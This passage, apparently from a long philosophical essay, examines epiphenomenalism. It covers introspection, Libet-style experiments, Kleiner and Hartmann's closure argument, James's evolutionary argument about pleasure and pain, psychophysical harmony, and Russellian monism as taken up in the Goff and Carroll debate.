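Chalmers's zombie twin resists it too. The twin spends his days at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness, and laments the fate of his own zombie twin, who does the same without being conscious. Everything the twin says about his inner life is false, but he and Chalmers type the same words for the same physical reasons.

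### Whether zombies discredit introspection

Carroll concludes from this, as Chalmers would not, that introspection about experience is unreliable if zombies are possible. Suppose there could be two physically identical worlds, one with experience and one without, and someone wants to know which she lives in. She looks inward, finds experiences and decides that she is in the conscious world. But her zombie counterpart would announce the same decision just as sincerely. By the rule for weighing evidence, the announcement does not shift the odds, because it is equally probable in both worlds. Since introspection was the only reason for looking beyond physics, Carroll thinks the zombie argument undermines itself.

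He pictures a person, on such views, as a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff". Her physical self can never look inside, because what she learned would change her behaviour, which these views rule out.

As it stands, the inference would also show that eyesight is unreliable, because a brain in a vat fed the right signals would be just as sure that it saw a table as someone who really sees one. Most people reject that conclusion. A method is reliable if it works in the world as it is and in circumstances that might easily arise. A zombie could exist only if the laws linking brains to experience were different, so the possibility of zombies does not show that introspection is unreliable. But eyesight works because tables reflect light into people's eyes and so cause beliefs about tables. Epiphenomenalists cannot explain the reliability of introspection in that way and need some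 other explanation.

### Two copies of a newspaper

William Robinson, an epiphenomenalist who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the subject, argues that people could know about their pains even if pains cause nothing. On the interactionist view, a brain event causes a pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and this causes a third, which leads to the words "I am in terrible pain". Interactionists think the third event conveys knowledge of the pain, although the pain is only its indirect cause. Robinson points out that this event contains no record of its own history, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the pain was among its causes or merely shared a cause with it. He thinks it conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not be happening unless the pain had just occurred. This is equally true on the epiphenomenalist view, in which the first brain event causes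 both the pain and the later brain events.

A woman reading a newspaper on a train can know the headline on another passenger's copy of the same edition without seeing it. The other copy has no effect on her, but both came off the same press, so hers would not carry this headline unless the other did too. If knowledge can work like this, premise 1 is false.

The reply also shows that the claim that the words would have come with or without the pain is ambiguous. If the woman with the headache had not been in pain and the laws of nature were the same, her brain would have been in a different state and she would not have complained. The words come without the pain only if her brain stays as it is and the law linking it to pain fails. Robinson's critics imagine that the law fails, but people ordinarily keep the laws fixed when they ask what would have happened. For example, people trust a thermometer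 even though it would give a wrong reading if mercury stopped expanding with heat.

An epiphenomenalist can also explain how people learn the right words for their experiences. A child bites into a lemon while an adult says "sour". The lemon causes one brain event and hearing the word causes another. After enough repetitions, the brain links them, so that the taste of a lemon makes the child say "sour". The same brain event now produces both the word and the sensation. As long as her brain is working normally, the child will therefore use the word for the sensation that sour things usually give her. She may sometimes use the wrong word, but people can make that mistake on any theory of consciousness.

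The doctor has a further reason to believe his patient. According to a common view, people infer that others are in pain by reasoning back from behaviour to its cause, which an epiphenomenalist cannot do. Robinson thinks people can instead reason forwards, from cause to effect. Other people's bodies are built much like one's own, so a pin probably hurts them too. Reasoning forwards is safer because different causes often have very similar effects. An actor, for example, can groan like a man with a broken leg. But the inference starts from a single case, one's own, so it depends on people knowing about their own pains.

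### Pauen's challenge

The newspaper reader knows about the other copy because she knows how newspapers are printed, and has probably seen two copies side by side. Epiphenomenalists hold that the laws linking brain events to experiences are separate from the laws of physics, so there could be a world with the same physics but without those linking laws. Michael Pauen (2006) asked what comparable evidence an epiphenomenalist could have that she does not live in such a world.

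Pauen granted that someone knows what she is feeling at this moment. But one moment is not enough to establish a law linking injury to pain, so she has to rely on her memory of earlier injuries that hurt. Memories depend on physical traces in the brain. If past pains had no physical effects, they left no traces of their own, and she would have the same traces if she had felt nothing or something quite different.

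Alexander Staudacher replied in the same year that this resembles the challenge to prove that one is not a brain in a vat. Nobody can meet that challenge, but physicists do not have to meet it before they study tables and chairs. He added that one could raise similar doubts about interactionism, and the encyclopedia suggests one about physicalism. Perhaps a pain is identical to a brain process combined with a phase of the Moon, while memory traces depend on the brain process alone. People's memories would then be the same whatever the phase of the Moon, so they could never tell whether they had been in pain.

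This shows that Pauen's demand for proof is too strict, but the cases are not quite alike. Tables explain why people seem to see tables better than a vat does. Past pains cannot explain anything about an epiphenomenalist's memories, because the brain processes that accompanied them already explain all of it. She can still appeal to simplicity. If she knows that she is in pain now and that a certain brain process is going on, it is simpler to suppose that the two also went together yesterday than that the law began this morning. That seems a fair answer, and physicalists need something similar to rule out the Moon. But it depends on her knowing about her present pain, and Robinson's reply cannot supply that knowledge without assuming the laws that Pauen questioned.

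### Direct acquaintance

Chalmers thinks people's knowledge of their present experiences doesn't depend on a causal or reliable connection to those experiences. Someone who believes there is a table because of a causal chain or a reliable process can wonder whether it has failed. He thinks nobody can wonder in the same way whether she is conscious. When philosophers invent scenarios in which all of a person's beliefs about the world are false, they leave her experiences unchanged. If a scenario had her experiencing flashing lights and a deafening noise, she would know at once that she was not in it, because she isn't having those experiences. So her experiences are already part of her evidence.

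Chalmers calls our relation to our own experiences acquaintance. On his view, having an experience acquaints us with it, which justifies the belief that we are having it. People can still make mistakes, for instance when they are distracted, and they never form beliefs about many of their experiences. His zombie twin has no experiences to serve as evidence, so the twin's judgements are unjustified even though the same brain processes produce them. Chalmers replies "So what?" to the objection that he would have formed the belief without the experience. Because he does have the experience, he has evidence that he would otherwise have lacked.

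A juror might decide from a defendant's haircut that he is guilty, and then sit through a trial that proves it. The juror's belief is true and he has excellent evidence for it, but most people would hesitate to say he knows the man is guilty, because the evidence had no effect on his belief. An epiphenomenalist's belief that she is in pain seems similar, because on her view the pain has no effect on the belief.

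Chalmers could answer by appealing to his view that an experience can be part of a belief about it. When someone attends to a patch of red and thinks that she is having *this* experience, the red sensation helps make the thought what it is. A zombie who said the same words would not have quite the same thought. Baysan reports that Yujin Nagasawa holds a similar view, that a felt quality partly constitutes a person's knowledge of it. If they are right, the comparison with the juror is unfair, because his belief doesn't contain the evidence in this way.

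I take what follows from this to be limited, but it is a real gain for the epiphenomenalist.

The woman with the headache may know that her head hurts, but her knowledge still plays no part in making her say so. Her words match what she knows only because the same brain process underlies both, as on Robinson's view. Her doctor isn't acquainted with her ache, so acquaintance gives him no reason to believe her. Chalmers accepts that no outside observer could tell him from his twin.

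He treats memory in a similar way. He recalls the tangy smell of mothballs in a cupboard from his childhood. On his account, a judgement he made at the time caused this memory, rather than his experience of the smell, and his acquaintance with the smell justified that judgement. He thinks this is enough for remembering, and that anyone who disagrees can say people "pseudo-remember" their experiences. This describes how memory could work if experiences accompanied his earlier judgements, but it would not persuade someone who shared Pauen's doubt that they did.

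On the milder form of epiphenomenalism that Baysan defends, a pain could cause someone to know about it without its painfulness contributing. This satisfies premise 1 as worded, but people also claim to know that the pain hurts. If the hurting contributed nothing to that belief, the original difficulty still applies to it. Baysan accepts that it would be paradoxical to hold three claims together: people are acquainted with felt qualities, acquaintance requires a causal connection, and felt qualities cause nothing. He advises epiphenomenalists to deny one of the first two.

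### Timing a decision

Scientists who study consciousness face a practical version of this problem, because they depend on what people report. The best-known case is Libet's experiment, in which people timed their urge to flex a wrist using a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up before voluntary movements, began roughly 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. It is too faint to see in a single recording, so Libet averaged about 40 at a time.

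People who think the urge came too late to cause the movement assume that the earlier brain activity had already started it. Libet himself thought a person could still veto the movement after feeling the urge.

Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues extended the gap to several seconds in 2008. People in a brain scanner chose freely between a left and a right button and reported when they had decided. A computer program could predict the choice from activity near the front of the brain up to about seven seconds before the reported decision, but it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight leaning towards one button, short of a decision, would be enough to produce this result.

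In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential itself. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Schurger and his colleagues suggested that the instruction to move at some point gives the brain a weak, steady push, that random fluctuations add to it, and that the movement begins when the total reaches a threshold. If x is the level of activity, it changes over a short time Δt by

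Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is the steady push, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number and c sets the size of the fluctuations. Experimenters line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. This selects stretches in which activity happened to be climbing towards the threshold, so the average rises smoothly. Averaging a river's level over the week before each of its floods would also show a steady rise, even if nothing at the start of the week had made a flood inevitable.

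The model predicts that people will respond sooner if their brain activity happens to be near the threshold when a signal comes. The researchers tested this by playing a click at an unpredictable moment while people were waiting to move, and asking them to respond to it as fast as possible. The fastest responses did follow a voltage drift like the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for the click. If the model is right, the brain commits to moving only when activity reaches the threshold, much closer to the time of the reported urge. That removes the main reason for thinking the urge comes too late to cause the movement. It does not show that the urge does cause it, since random fluctuations and thresholds are also physical.

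Critics also point out that flexing a wrist for no reason is a poor model of deciding whether to take a job. But even if the experiment had studied weightier decisions and the timing were beyond dispute, it would be problematic evidence for epiphenomenalism. According to *The Libet paradigm and a dilemma for epiphenomenalism* (2024), no study that relies on reports of awareness can support the view, because the experimenters would first have to rule out a causal role for consciousness.

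When a participant reports where the spot was when she became aware of the urge, her awareness may have helped to cause the report. If it did, an experience has had a physical effect and epiphenomenalism is false. If it did not, the experimenters need some other reason to think the report gives the right time. Robinson can reply that the brain process that produces the urge might also produce the report. This is consistent, but the experimenters would then be assuming that one process produces both in order to interpret their data, so they could not present the data as evidence for that assumption.

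The dilemma does not rule out the narrower conclusion that an urge might come too late to move the wrist but still affect what the participant says about it afterwards. Libet's experiment did not test whether experiences influence reports, as the Stanford Encyclopedia also notes. People can be wrong about why they did something but still right about how it felt, so studies in which people wrongly believed they were controlling a movement do not test this either. Nor do studies in which, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977, people gave reasons for their judgements that were not the real causes.

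### What a drug rating measures

The second step of the argument for epiphenomenalism also uses reports. The evidence that ketanserin cuts an LSD trip short is that volunteers gave much lower ratings after taking it. The researchers observed a change in the numbers people chose and inferred a change in experience.

Inferring experiences from ratings is easier on the interactionist's chain, where different ratings require different experiences, than on the fork, where they do not. If the fork is right, ketanserin could in principle have lowered the ratings while the trip continued at full strength, even as the volunteers reported that it was over. Asking them the next day would not help, because their answers would also be reports.

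The possibility that the ratings don't match the experiences is not a serious worry, and an epiphenomenalist can dismiss it by assuming that the brain processes behind the ratings accompany the right experiences. But she needs that assumption before she can use the trial as evidence that experience depends on the brain. An identity theorist needs to assume less, because she thinks the trip is a brain process that can itself cause the rating. The epiphenomenalist could take LSD herself and be acquainted with its effects, but she would have to trust her memory to compare the trip with its fading.

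### Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem

Researchers test theories of consciousness by comparing the experience a theory predicts with the experience they infer from a report. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel imagine replacing the system that produces the reports with one that works differently inside but produces the same reports. Researchers would still infer the same experience, so if a theory now predicts a different one, either the theory is false or the reports can't be trusted. They say one way to avoid this problem is to consider theories that deny causal closure. In *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), Ganesh defends theories that define experience by its function.

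Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, turn directly against closure. They claim to prove that no experiment could ever distinguish between two theories of consciousness that both accept it. Their proof rests on three assumptions:

1. A theory that obeys closure makes no changes to what natural science says about physical events. If P is the set of all physical events that science explains, predicts or determines, now or in the future, then every physical event in the theory also belongs to P, perhaps under another description.
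2. Scientists have to store or transmit a result before they can analyse it, whether as magnetised regions on a hard disk, ink on paper or sound waves in the air. Physical events therefore determine the data. Write d(P) for the data that the events in P determine.
3. Describing the same events in other words does not change the data. Nor does adding more events to a set that already includes those in the storage device.

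Now take two theories that obey closure, with physical events P₁ and P₂. Both sets include the events in the storage device, since otherwise there would be no experiment, and both belong to P. So

d(P₁) = d(P) = d(P₂)

and the two theories allow exactly the same data in every possible experiment. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is unscientific. They apply the result to identity theory, illusionism, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, on which a person becomes conscious of information when it spreads widely through the brain. They want researchers to give up closure and to say how consciousness changes the reports that people make.

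The best reply is that Kleiner and Hartmann's definition of closure is too strict. Suppose one theory says that people see a flash as soon as their visual cortex responds to it, and another says that they see it only once the information has spread to the front of the brain. Both add that people usually report what they see. The theories then make different predictions about when someone will press a button, and an experiment can prove one of them wrong. The losing theory included a button press that never happened. Because this event is not in P, the theory did not obey closure by Kleiner and Hartmann's definition. But its supporters only made a mistake about the brain, and never suggested that experience interferes with physics. On this definition, only a theory that is right about every physical event can obey closure, so two such theories will naturally agree about the data. Kleiner and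 Hartmann themselves allow that theories may be wrong about physical events and that experiments may help to reveal this.

Part of the problem remains, because supporters of the losing theory could drop the claim about reports and say that people see many flashes they cannot report. The two theories might then agree about every physical event and differ only about which events come with experience, and no data could show which is right.

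Physicists can test theories of temperature despite closure. Kleiner and Hartmann explain that temperature appears in the equations for how molecules behave, so a different theory of temperature would lead physicists to expect different behaviour from the molecules. An identity theorist can say something similar about pain. If pain is a brain process, researchers can look for the process that makes people wince, complain and reach for tablets, and treat reports as some of its effects. An epiphenomenalist cannot search for pain in this way, because on her view it has no effects.

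## Why feelings fit what is good and bad for the body

If feelings have no effects, it is odd that they match what is good and bad for the body. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while food and rest after hard work feel good. Many people think evolution explains this match, and that it could do so only if feelings influence what animals do.

### Consciousness as a by-product

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1978 that if Huxley were right, the mind would be useless and so could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, sets out the reasoning like this:

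1. Experience evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless.
3. Useless features do not evolve.
4. So epiphenomenalism is false.

The third premise is false. Frank Jackson's example is the polar bear's heavy coat. The weight doesn't help the bear, but it comes with a thick coat, which keeps the bear warm. Similarly, brain processes that help an animal survive will spread through a population, and any experiences they produce will spread with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the brain processes are sufficient causes of the useful behaviour, natural selection has nothing further to explain.

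Nichols and Grantham try to strengthen the objection in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*. Biologists can sometimes tell from an organ's complexity that natural selection shaped it, even if they don't know what it does, and Nichols and Grantham think the same reasoning applies to experience. But experience might get its complexity from brain processes, as a tree's shadow gets its shape from the branches. The complexity of experience would then need no separate explanation.

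William James proposed a more specific function for consciousness in *Are We Automata?* (1879). He pointed out that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres is very predictable, and croaks once for each pinch under the arms, while nobody can predict what an intact frog will do. James thought a large brain reacts to such slight influences that it would do crazy things as often as sensible ones unless something biased it toward the sensible ones, and he suggested that consciousness does this. He also noticed that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit.

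These arguments have become less convincing. Neuroscientists now know a good deal about how rewards change the connections between nerve cells and make successful behaviour more likely, which is a physical way of loading the dice. The brain activity behind a difficult decision might simply produce more vivid experiences than the activity behind a habit. James himself conceded that, "with better knowledge", we might find that an unstable brain acts appropriately on average without help from consciousness.

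### James's stronger argument

Another argument in the same article has held up much better, and James repeated it almost word for word in 1890. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained the match between feelings and bodily needs by natural selection, since animals that enjoyed harmful things would die out. James agreed that an animal that enjoyed suffocating might hold its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But this explanation works only if the enjoyment makes the animal keep its head there. If feelings do nothing, James argued, burning could just as well "give a thrill of delight" and breathing could cause agony.

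Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, restates this in three steps:

1. Beneficial things are mostly pleasant and harmful things are mostly unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects, natural selection can explain it.

Robinson is an epiphenomenalist, but he calls the argument "formidable".

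Feelings don't always match what is good or bad for the body. Many people enjoy being drunk, for example, although it harms them. James answered that such exceptions involve experiences that are not vital or not universal. He quoted the physiologist Fick, who remarked that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or have nerves that could stand it. Klein's *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (2019) explains why James attributed the basic pleasures and pains to natural selection. Unlike a taste for whisky, they follow inborn patterns that go with particular brain states and that people everywhere share.

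James also considered the reply that the awful feeling of holding one's breath might be only a sign that something is blocking a nervous impulse, and does nothing itself. He allowed that this might be true of breathing, an old and well-established habit, but doubted that it would work for hunger, or for hesitant actions that have not yet become habits. He may have dismissed the idea too quickly, because an epiphenomenalist can say that a law of nature makes certain brain processes feel bad wherever they occur.

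### A creature that enjoys burns

In a thought experiment, Hilda, the woman who touched the hot stove, has a twin with exactly the same brain and body but with pleasures and pains reversed. When the twin touches the stove, she feels delight, but her hand still jerks away, and she winces, runs cold water over it and tells everyone how much it hurts. That evening she is in agony as she eats her favourite dinner, but she asks for a second helping. Her friends notice nothing odd, and she will live as long as Hilda and have as many children.

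Spencer's animal died because its pleasure kept it under water. But the twin's pleasure doesn't keep her hand on the stove, so natural selection can't favour Hilda over her.

But if laws of nature link each brain process to an experience, identical brains produce identical feelings, so Hilda and her twin could not live in the same world. The twin belongs to a world with different linking laws, which evolution can't influence, so she isn't a mutant that evolution failed to remove.

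This lets an epiphenomenalist explain part of the match. Let A be the brain process that makes animals avoid things, and suppose A feels bad. Animals whose brains respond to burns with A will tend to survive, so burns will come to feel bad. Evolution explains why burns produce A, but not why A feels bad rather than delightful.

Mørch thinks that, before we look at the evidence, a complete reversal, with pleasure accompanying what harms the body and pain accompanying what benefits it, is as likely as the actual match. Pain might also have accompanied something neutral, such as seeing colours or hearing background noise. The probability of getting the actual match by luck is therefore less than a half, and perhaps much less.

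Some physicists explain why the constants of nature permit life by supposing that there are many universes and that living observers can only find themselves in one where life is possible. She also rejects this kind of explanation for why feelings fit what is good and bad for the body, because people with reversed feelings would still be alive to observe them, even if eating felt unpleasant.

But a probability below a half is not very alarming, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to laws of nature. James's long list of examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because burns, hunger and suffocation may all feel bad for the same reason, which is that they set off A. If so, the whole list amounts to one coincidence.

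### Psychophysical harmony

The match extends well beyond pleasure and pain. Cutter and Crummett's *Psychophysical Harmony* is named for the general fact that experiences suit the behaviour and reports that accompany them. When someone curves her hands to catch a ball and says that it is round, she also has a visual experience of something round, which gives her a reason to believe what she says. If experience causes nothing physical, she would have moved and spoken the same way even if the linking laws had given her an experience of a triangle or of a constant buzzing noise.

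If everyone's experiences of red and green had always been swapped, people would have learnt to use the word "red" for the experience we call green, and what they said would still be true. But if only orange and green were swapped, people's brains would be the same, so they would still say, falsely, that red looks more like orange than like green.

This is a problem for Robinson's comparison with two copies of a newspaper, which relied on a common cause. Cutter and Crummett describe two machines that print words and make sounds. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD". The second makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A common cause inside each machine could explain why a given word always comes with a given sound, but not why the second machine's words describe its sounds.

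How children learn words such as "sour" explains some of this, but not why people are right that two colours look alike, or that a burn feels terrible.

Luck is therefore a worse explanation of harmony than of James's examples alone. Cutter and Crummett take harmony as evidence for God, who would have a reason to arrange it. Suppose that, before considering harmony, God is a tenth as likely to exist as not, and that harmony is 50 times more likely if God exists than if he doesn't. The odds then become 1/10 × 50 = 5, or 5 to 1 in favour of God's existence. Cutter and Crummett invented these figures as an illustration, although they regard 50 as conservative.

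It isn't obvious that a kind creator would choose harmony in a world where pain has no effects. The creator could have let people with burns scream, pull away and look for cold water without feeling agony. Cutter and Crummett think harmony is valuable because it lets people respond rationally to what they experience, but we have to weigh that benefit against a great deal of suffering.

### Pleasure as whatever reward produces

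Robinson's own answer to James doesn't rely on luck or God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes two kinds of brain event. Events in the sensory systems produce sensations, such as the taste of sugar, while events in the reward system make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to them. He then proposes that in any possible world "pleasure" refers to whatever these reward events produce in consciousness.

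If he is right, Hilda's twin does not enjoy her burn. Touching the stove produces the brain events that lead to avoidance rather than repetition, so whatever she feels isn't pleasure. Food is pleasant because it activates the reward system, and natural selection explains why food has that effect. An animal needs its senses to tell things apart and its reward system to make quick decisions, and it won't survive long unless the two work together.

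This seems to rename the twin's feeling without changing it. Suppose that eating dinner gave everyone the experience Hilda has when she burns her hand. Robinson would have to call that experience pleasure, but it would still feel dreadful. James wanted to know why eating dinner doesn't feel that way.

Robinson could reply that a feeling is dreadful only because of its connection with avoidance. Cutter and Crummett argue against views of this kind by imagining a mind with no body that has exactly the same experience as someone being tortured. The experience would surely be terrible, even though it had no connection with any behaviour. Epiphenomenalists should find this especially hard to deny, because they separate how pain feels from what the body does.

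### Whether believing in effects helps

Identity theorists have a simpler answer. They say that no mismatch was ever possible. If pain is the same thing as brain process A, then A could no more feel delightful than water could lack hydrogen, so Hilda's twin is impossible.

The philosopher Joseph Corabi objects that an explanation should make the match less surprising to someone who doesn't already know about it, and Robinson agrees. Physicalists say that pain is some physical process, but this doesn't specify which one. Before investigating, someone could reasonably think that pain might turn out to be the process that makes animals approach things.

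Interactionists have the same trouble. They believe that pain affects the brain, but its effects depend on the laws. If pleasure made animals avoid things, then natural selection would have favoured animals that felt delight when they burnt themselves, since the delight would have made them pull away. Each view has its own version of the reversed world:

| View | How feelings could have come out reversed |
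|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | By law, the brain process for avoidance produces pleasure |
| Interactionism | By law, pleasure makes animals avoid things |
| Identity theory | Pleasure turns out to be the brain process for avoidance |

Without hindsight, none of these looks clearly more or less likely than the others, so the match isn't evidence for one of the three views over another. Supporters of each view can add a law or identity that gives the right result, but all three additions are equally ad hoc.

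An identity theorist may object that the claim that pain is A needs no explanation, just as nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. Mørch answers by comparing this claim to the view that everything happens by absolute necessity. On that view every event had to occur, but people don't treat every event as evidence for it, because it doesn't help them predict any particular event. Her answer seems right. If pain is A, the match between feelings and what is good or bad for the body isn't luck, but it gives no extra reason to think that pain is A.

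One kind of physicalist does predict the match, by holding that the word "pain" means a state that makes creatures avoid its cause. But then the match would be true by definition and should puzzle no one, just as no one wonders why bachelors are unmarried. James's question makes sense to most people, which suggests that they mean something else by "pain".

James was therefore right that epiphenomenalists must explain why feelings fit what is good and bad for the body, but wrong to think that giving feelings some effect on behaviour would explain it. Feelings must have the right effects, and natural selection can't guarantee that they do.

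### Laws that favour the right response

Adrian Kent bases his case for new laws of physics partly on James's argument. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, he puts the probability of new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2. He mentions several ways to look for them, including checking quantum computers for anomalous outputs and running quantum experiments in which widely separated people observe the results directly. He accepts that existing physics describes living creatures very well, so the new effects would have to be very subtle.

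Kent also admits that he is "still struggling" even to sketch a model that would explain why consciousness seems so well adapted. The reversed worlds show why this is hard. A law that merely let experience affect matter could just as well push animals towards fire. The law Kent needs would have to make pain drive them away, yet be too subtle for anyone to have noticed so far.

Bradford Saad suggested such a law in 2019. According to Cutter and Crummett, he proposes that an experience causes, within certain limits, whichever physical state would be the most appropriate response to it. Pain gives people a reason to get away from its source, so the law favours brain states that lead them to move away. It would also favour true reports over false ones.

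This would explain harmony, but only by making the behaviour of matter depend on what someone has good reason to do, which no known law of physics does. Cutter and Crummett don't object to that, but they notice that the law could run in the opposite direction, so that the brain produces whichever experience best suits what it is making the body do. Process A would feel bad because feeling bad gives people a reason to avoid something. This version doesn't require experience to have any effects, so an epiphenomenalist could adopt it. So a law about appropriate responses might solve James's problem, but it gives no reason to prefer interactionism.

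### Pain that repels by its nature

Mørch tries to do without a special law for each feeling. On her "phenomenal powers view", pain makes people try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, and pleasure attracts them for the same reason. Pain might conceivably have no effects, but Mørch thinks that if it has effects because of how it feels, they could only be of this kind. This rules out the interactionist's reversed world.

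Mørch's main example is Maya, who has never felt pain because of a rare medical condition. Maya has grown up in isolation and doesn't know that pain makes people avoid things. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this single experience that anyone who felt the same way would try to make it stop, unless they had some other motive. She wouldn't need to see it happen repeatedly, as she would to learn that barometers fall before storms.

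If this is right, one general principle, together with natural selection and what everyone already knows about how pain and pleasure feel, explains the whole match between feelings and what is good or bad for the body. It also leaves nothing more to explain about why pain repels us, and anyone who still asks can only try to remember what pain is like.

Mørch's claim is about pain that includes unpleasantness. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who thinks they have lost the unpleasant part of ordinary pain and kept the rest, so on this view they are not a counterexample. There is also evidence of the opposite case, in which someone feels only unpleasantness and can't describe it further.

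Maya may have learnt more from the nail than Mørch allows. She would have felt herself wanting the pain to stop, and her foot would probably have moved, so she could be generalising from one observed case. Mørch considers whether people merely associate pain with avoidance, perhaps from birth, but replies that when people associate two things, they can normally still imagine one without the other. For example, people expect objects to affect each other only by contact, but they can imagine one object moving another from a distance.

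However, other people can't treat Maya's verdict as evidence against epiphenomenalism. If epiphenomenalism is true, a twin with reversed feelings would feel delight on stepping on the nail and still say, just as confidently, that such a feeling would make anyone avoid it.

Trying to do something is also different from doing it. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to imagine pain, by its nature, making someone try to get more of it. But they can easily imagine pain having useless physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch accepts that her view may predict only what people try to do, and suggests that natural selection might favour creatures whose attempts succeed.

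That doesn't work on its own. An animal could find food painful and try to get away from it, but move its mouth towards the food with every attempt. It would eat well and leave plenty of offspring. Mørch instead assumes that attempts generally succeed. She is right that no rival view explains why they do either, but their success is itself an example of harmony, so part of the puzzle remains.

Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James against Robinson and Popper but thinks Mørch's and Saad's accounts are both incomplete without the further claim that the self has causal powers. This claim has some appeal, because Hilda herself moves away from the stove, and she does so because she minds the pain. But giving her self the power to move her hand doesn't explain why her hand moves back when she tries to pull it back. If her self is more than her brain, it would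 also have to change what the particles in her brain do, and physicists have found no sign of that.

Mørch's view faces the same problem with physics if pain is non-physical. She doubts that standard physicalists can accept it either, because nothing that physics describes has effects someone could predict just from knowing what it feels like. She thinks the view fits best with Russellian monism, which would place the feeling of pain inside the physical causes.

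## The proposal that experience is the inner nature of matter

The idea of placing experience inside physical causes goes back to Bertrand Russell's point in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes how matter is structured and what it does, but not what has that structure.

A physicist can say, for example, that two negatively charged particles repel each other, that a negative and a positive one attract each other, and how strong the force is at any distance. All of this concerns what charged things do to other charged things. Mass is similar, since a particle's mass determines how much a given force will accelerate it. Physics textbooks don't explain what charge or mass is apart from these effects, and Russell later wrote that "as to this, physics is silent".

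In *Putting Consciousness First*, the philosopher Philip Goff compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. The rules define a bishop by how it moves, but any actual bishop is made of something. Similarly, a ball tends to roll when pushed because it is round. Russell's followers think an electron's tendency to repel other electrons must also depend on some underlying property.

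Some philosophers disagree and hold that charge is nothing more than what it does. Others find it implausible that the world could consist entirely of relations and tendencies, without anything that has them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* reports. Physicists can't settle this by experiment, because both sides expect the same results.

Russellian monists propose that the underlying properties are experiences or ingredients of experience. The first version is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature. An electron would have some extremely simple experience, probably nothing like pain or seeing red. In the second version, an electron feels nothing, but its inner nature can help make up an experience when enough matter is arranged in the right way.

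The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a reason in 1928 for thinking that the inner nature of matter is experience. He argued that physicists know matter only through instrument readings, except that each of us also knows part of our own brain from the inside, where we find consciousness. He suspected that the rest of matter had a similar nature. That is a lot to infer from one case, especially as a brain is such an unusual piece of matter. But the proposal is attractive because it would give matter the inner nature it seems to need and also give experience a place in the physical world.

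### One cause instead of two

When Hilda turns on the tap to cool her burnt hand, a physicist could in principle trace the movement back through her nerves to earlier events in her brain. A Russellian monist accepts this but adds that the physicist has described only the structure and effects of those events, and that Hilda's pain is part of their inner nature. On this view, the pain is part of what moves the particles along their predicted paths, so it doesn't need to push any of them off course.

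*The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation* (Howell 2014) describes three ways to use this proposal against the exclusion argument. First, a Russellian monist can deny that there are two properties, and say that physicists describe an experiential property by its effects. Second, she can say that the properties physicists describe are never enough by themselves, because they couldn't exist without an inner nature. Causal closure still holds in one sense, since every physical event with a cause has a sufficient cause that physicists could describe. Third, she can accept that there are two properties but deny that they compete. A ball's roundness and its tendency to roll are both relevant to its rolling down a hill, and nobody thinks that one makes the other irrelevant.

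The view also has an answer to the arguments about Mary and zombies. Mary's black-and-white lessons taught her only about structure, so she can learn something new about matter when she sees red. People who think they are imagining a zombie may be imagining a creature that copies only a person's physical structure. If the copy also included the inner nature of that person's matter, it might have to include the person's experience.

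### Goff and Carroll

Carroll wrote his main paper on consciousness and physics in response to Goff's book *Galileo's Error*. In the paper, he argues that anyone who adds mental properties to physics must either change the known laws or accept that the new properties have no influence on what matter does. He also criticises panpsychists for comparing consciousness to charge. Charge has obvious effects, since an electric field pushes positive and negative particles in opposite directions. An electron's charge also never changes, whereas conscious states change.

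Goff replies that charge *is* a form of consciousness, not just something comparable to one, so whatever charge does, that form of consciousness does. Human experience keeps changing because brains keep changing, but a very simple mind could have the same experience for ever. Carroll describes a chain from a physical state to a mental state to behaviour, but on Goff's view there is no step from the physical to the mental, because the two properties are the same thing. Carroll also suggests that if all electrons were in the same mood, the mood would do nothing, but for Goff the mood would be the charge and would do whatever charge does.

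Goff and Carroll debated the question for three hours in November 2021 on Mind Chat, a podcast that Goff hosts with Keith Frankish. Afterwards Goff suggested on Twitter that consciousness underlies behaviour as a computer's hardware underlies its software. Carroll answered that the same program can run on different hardware, which computer scientists call substrate independence, so nobody can say that the nature of the hardware influenced the result. He argued that consciousness would likewise get no "credit at all for our behavior". He had made the same point with the example of a coffee cup on a table, which stays up whether the table is wooden or iron.

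In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, Goff replied that substrate independence means only that different hardware can perform the same function, not that the hardware does nothing. He thinks that if consciousness underlies his behaviour the way his laptop's hardware underlies Microsoft Word, it has as large a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

### Doing the work and explaining the result

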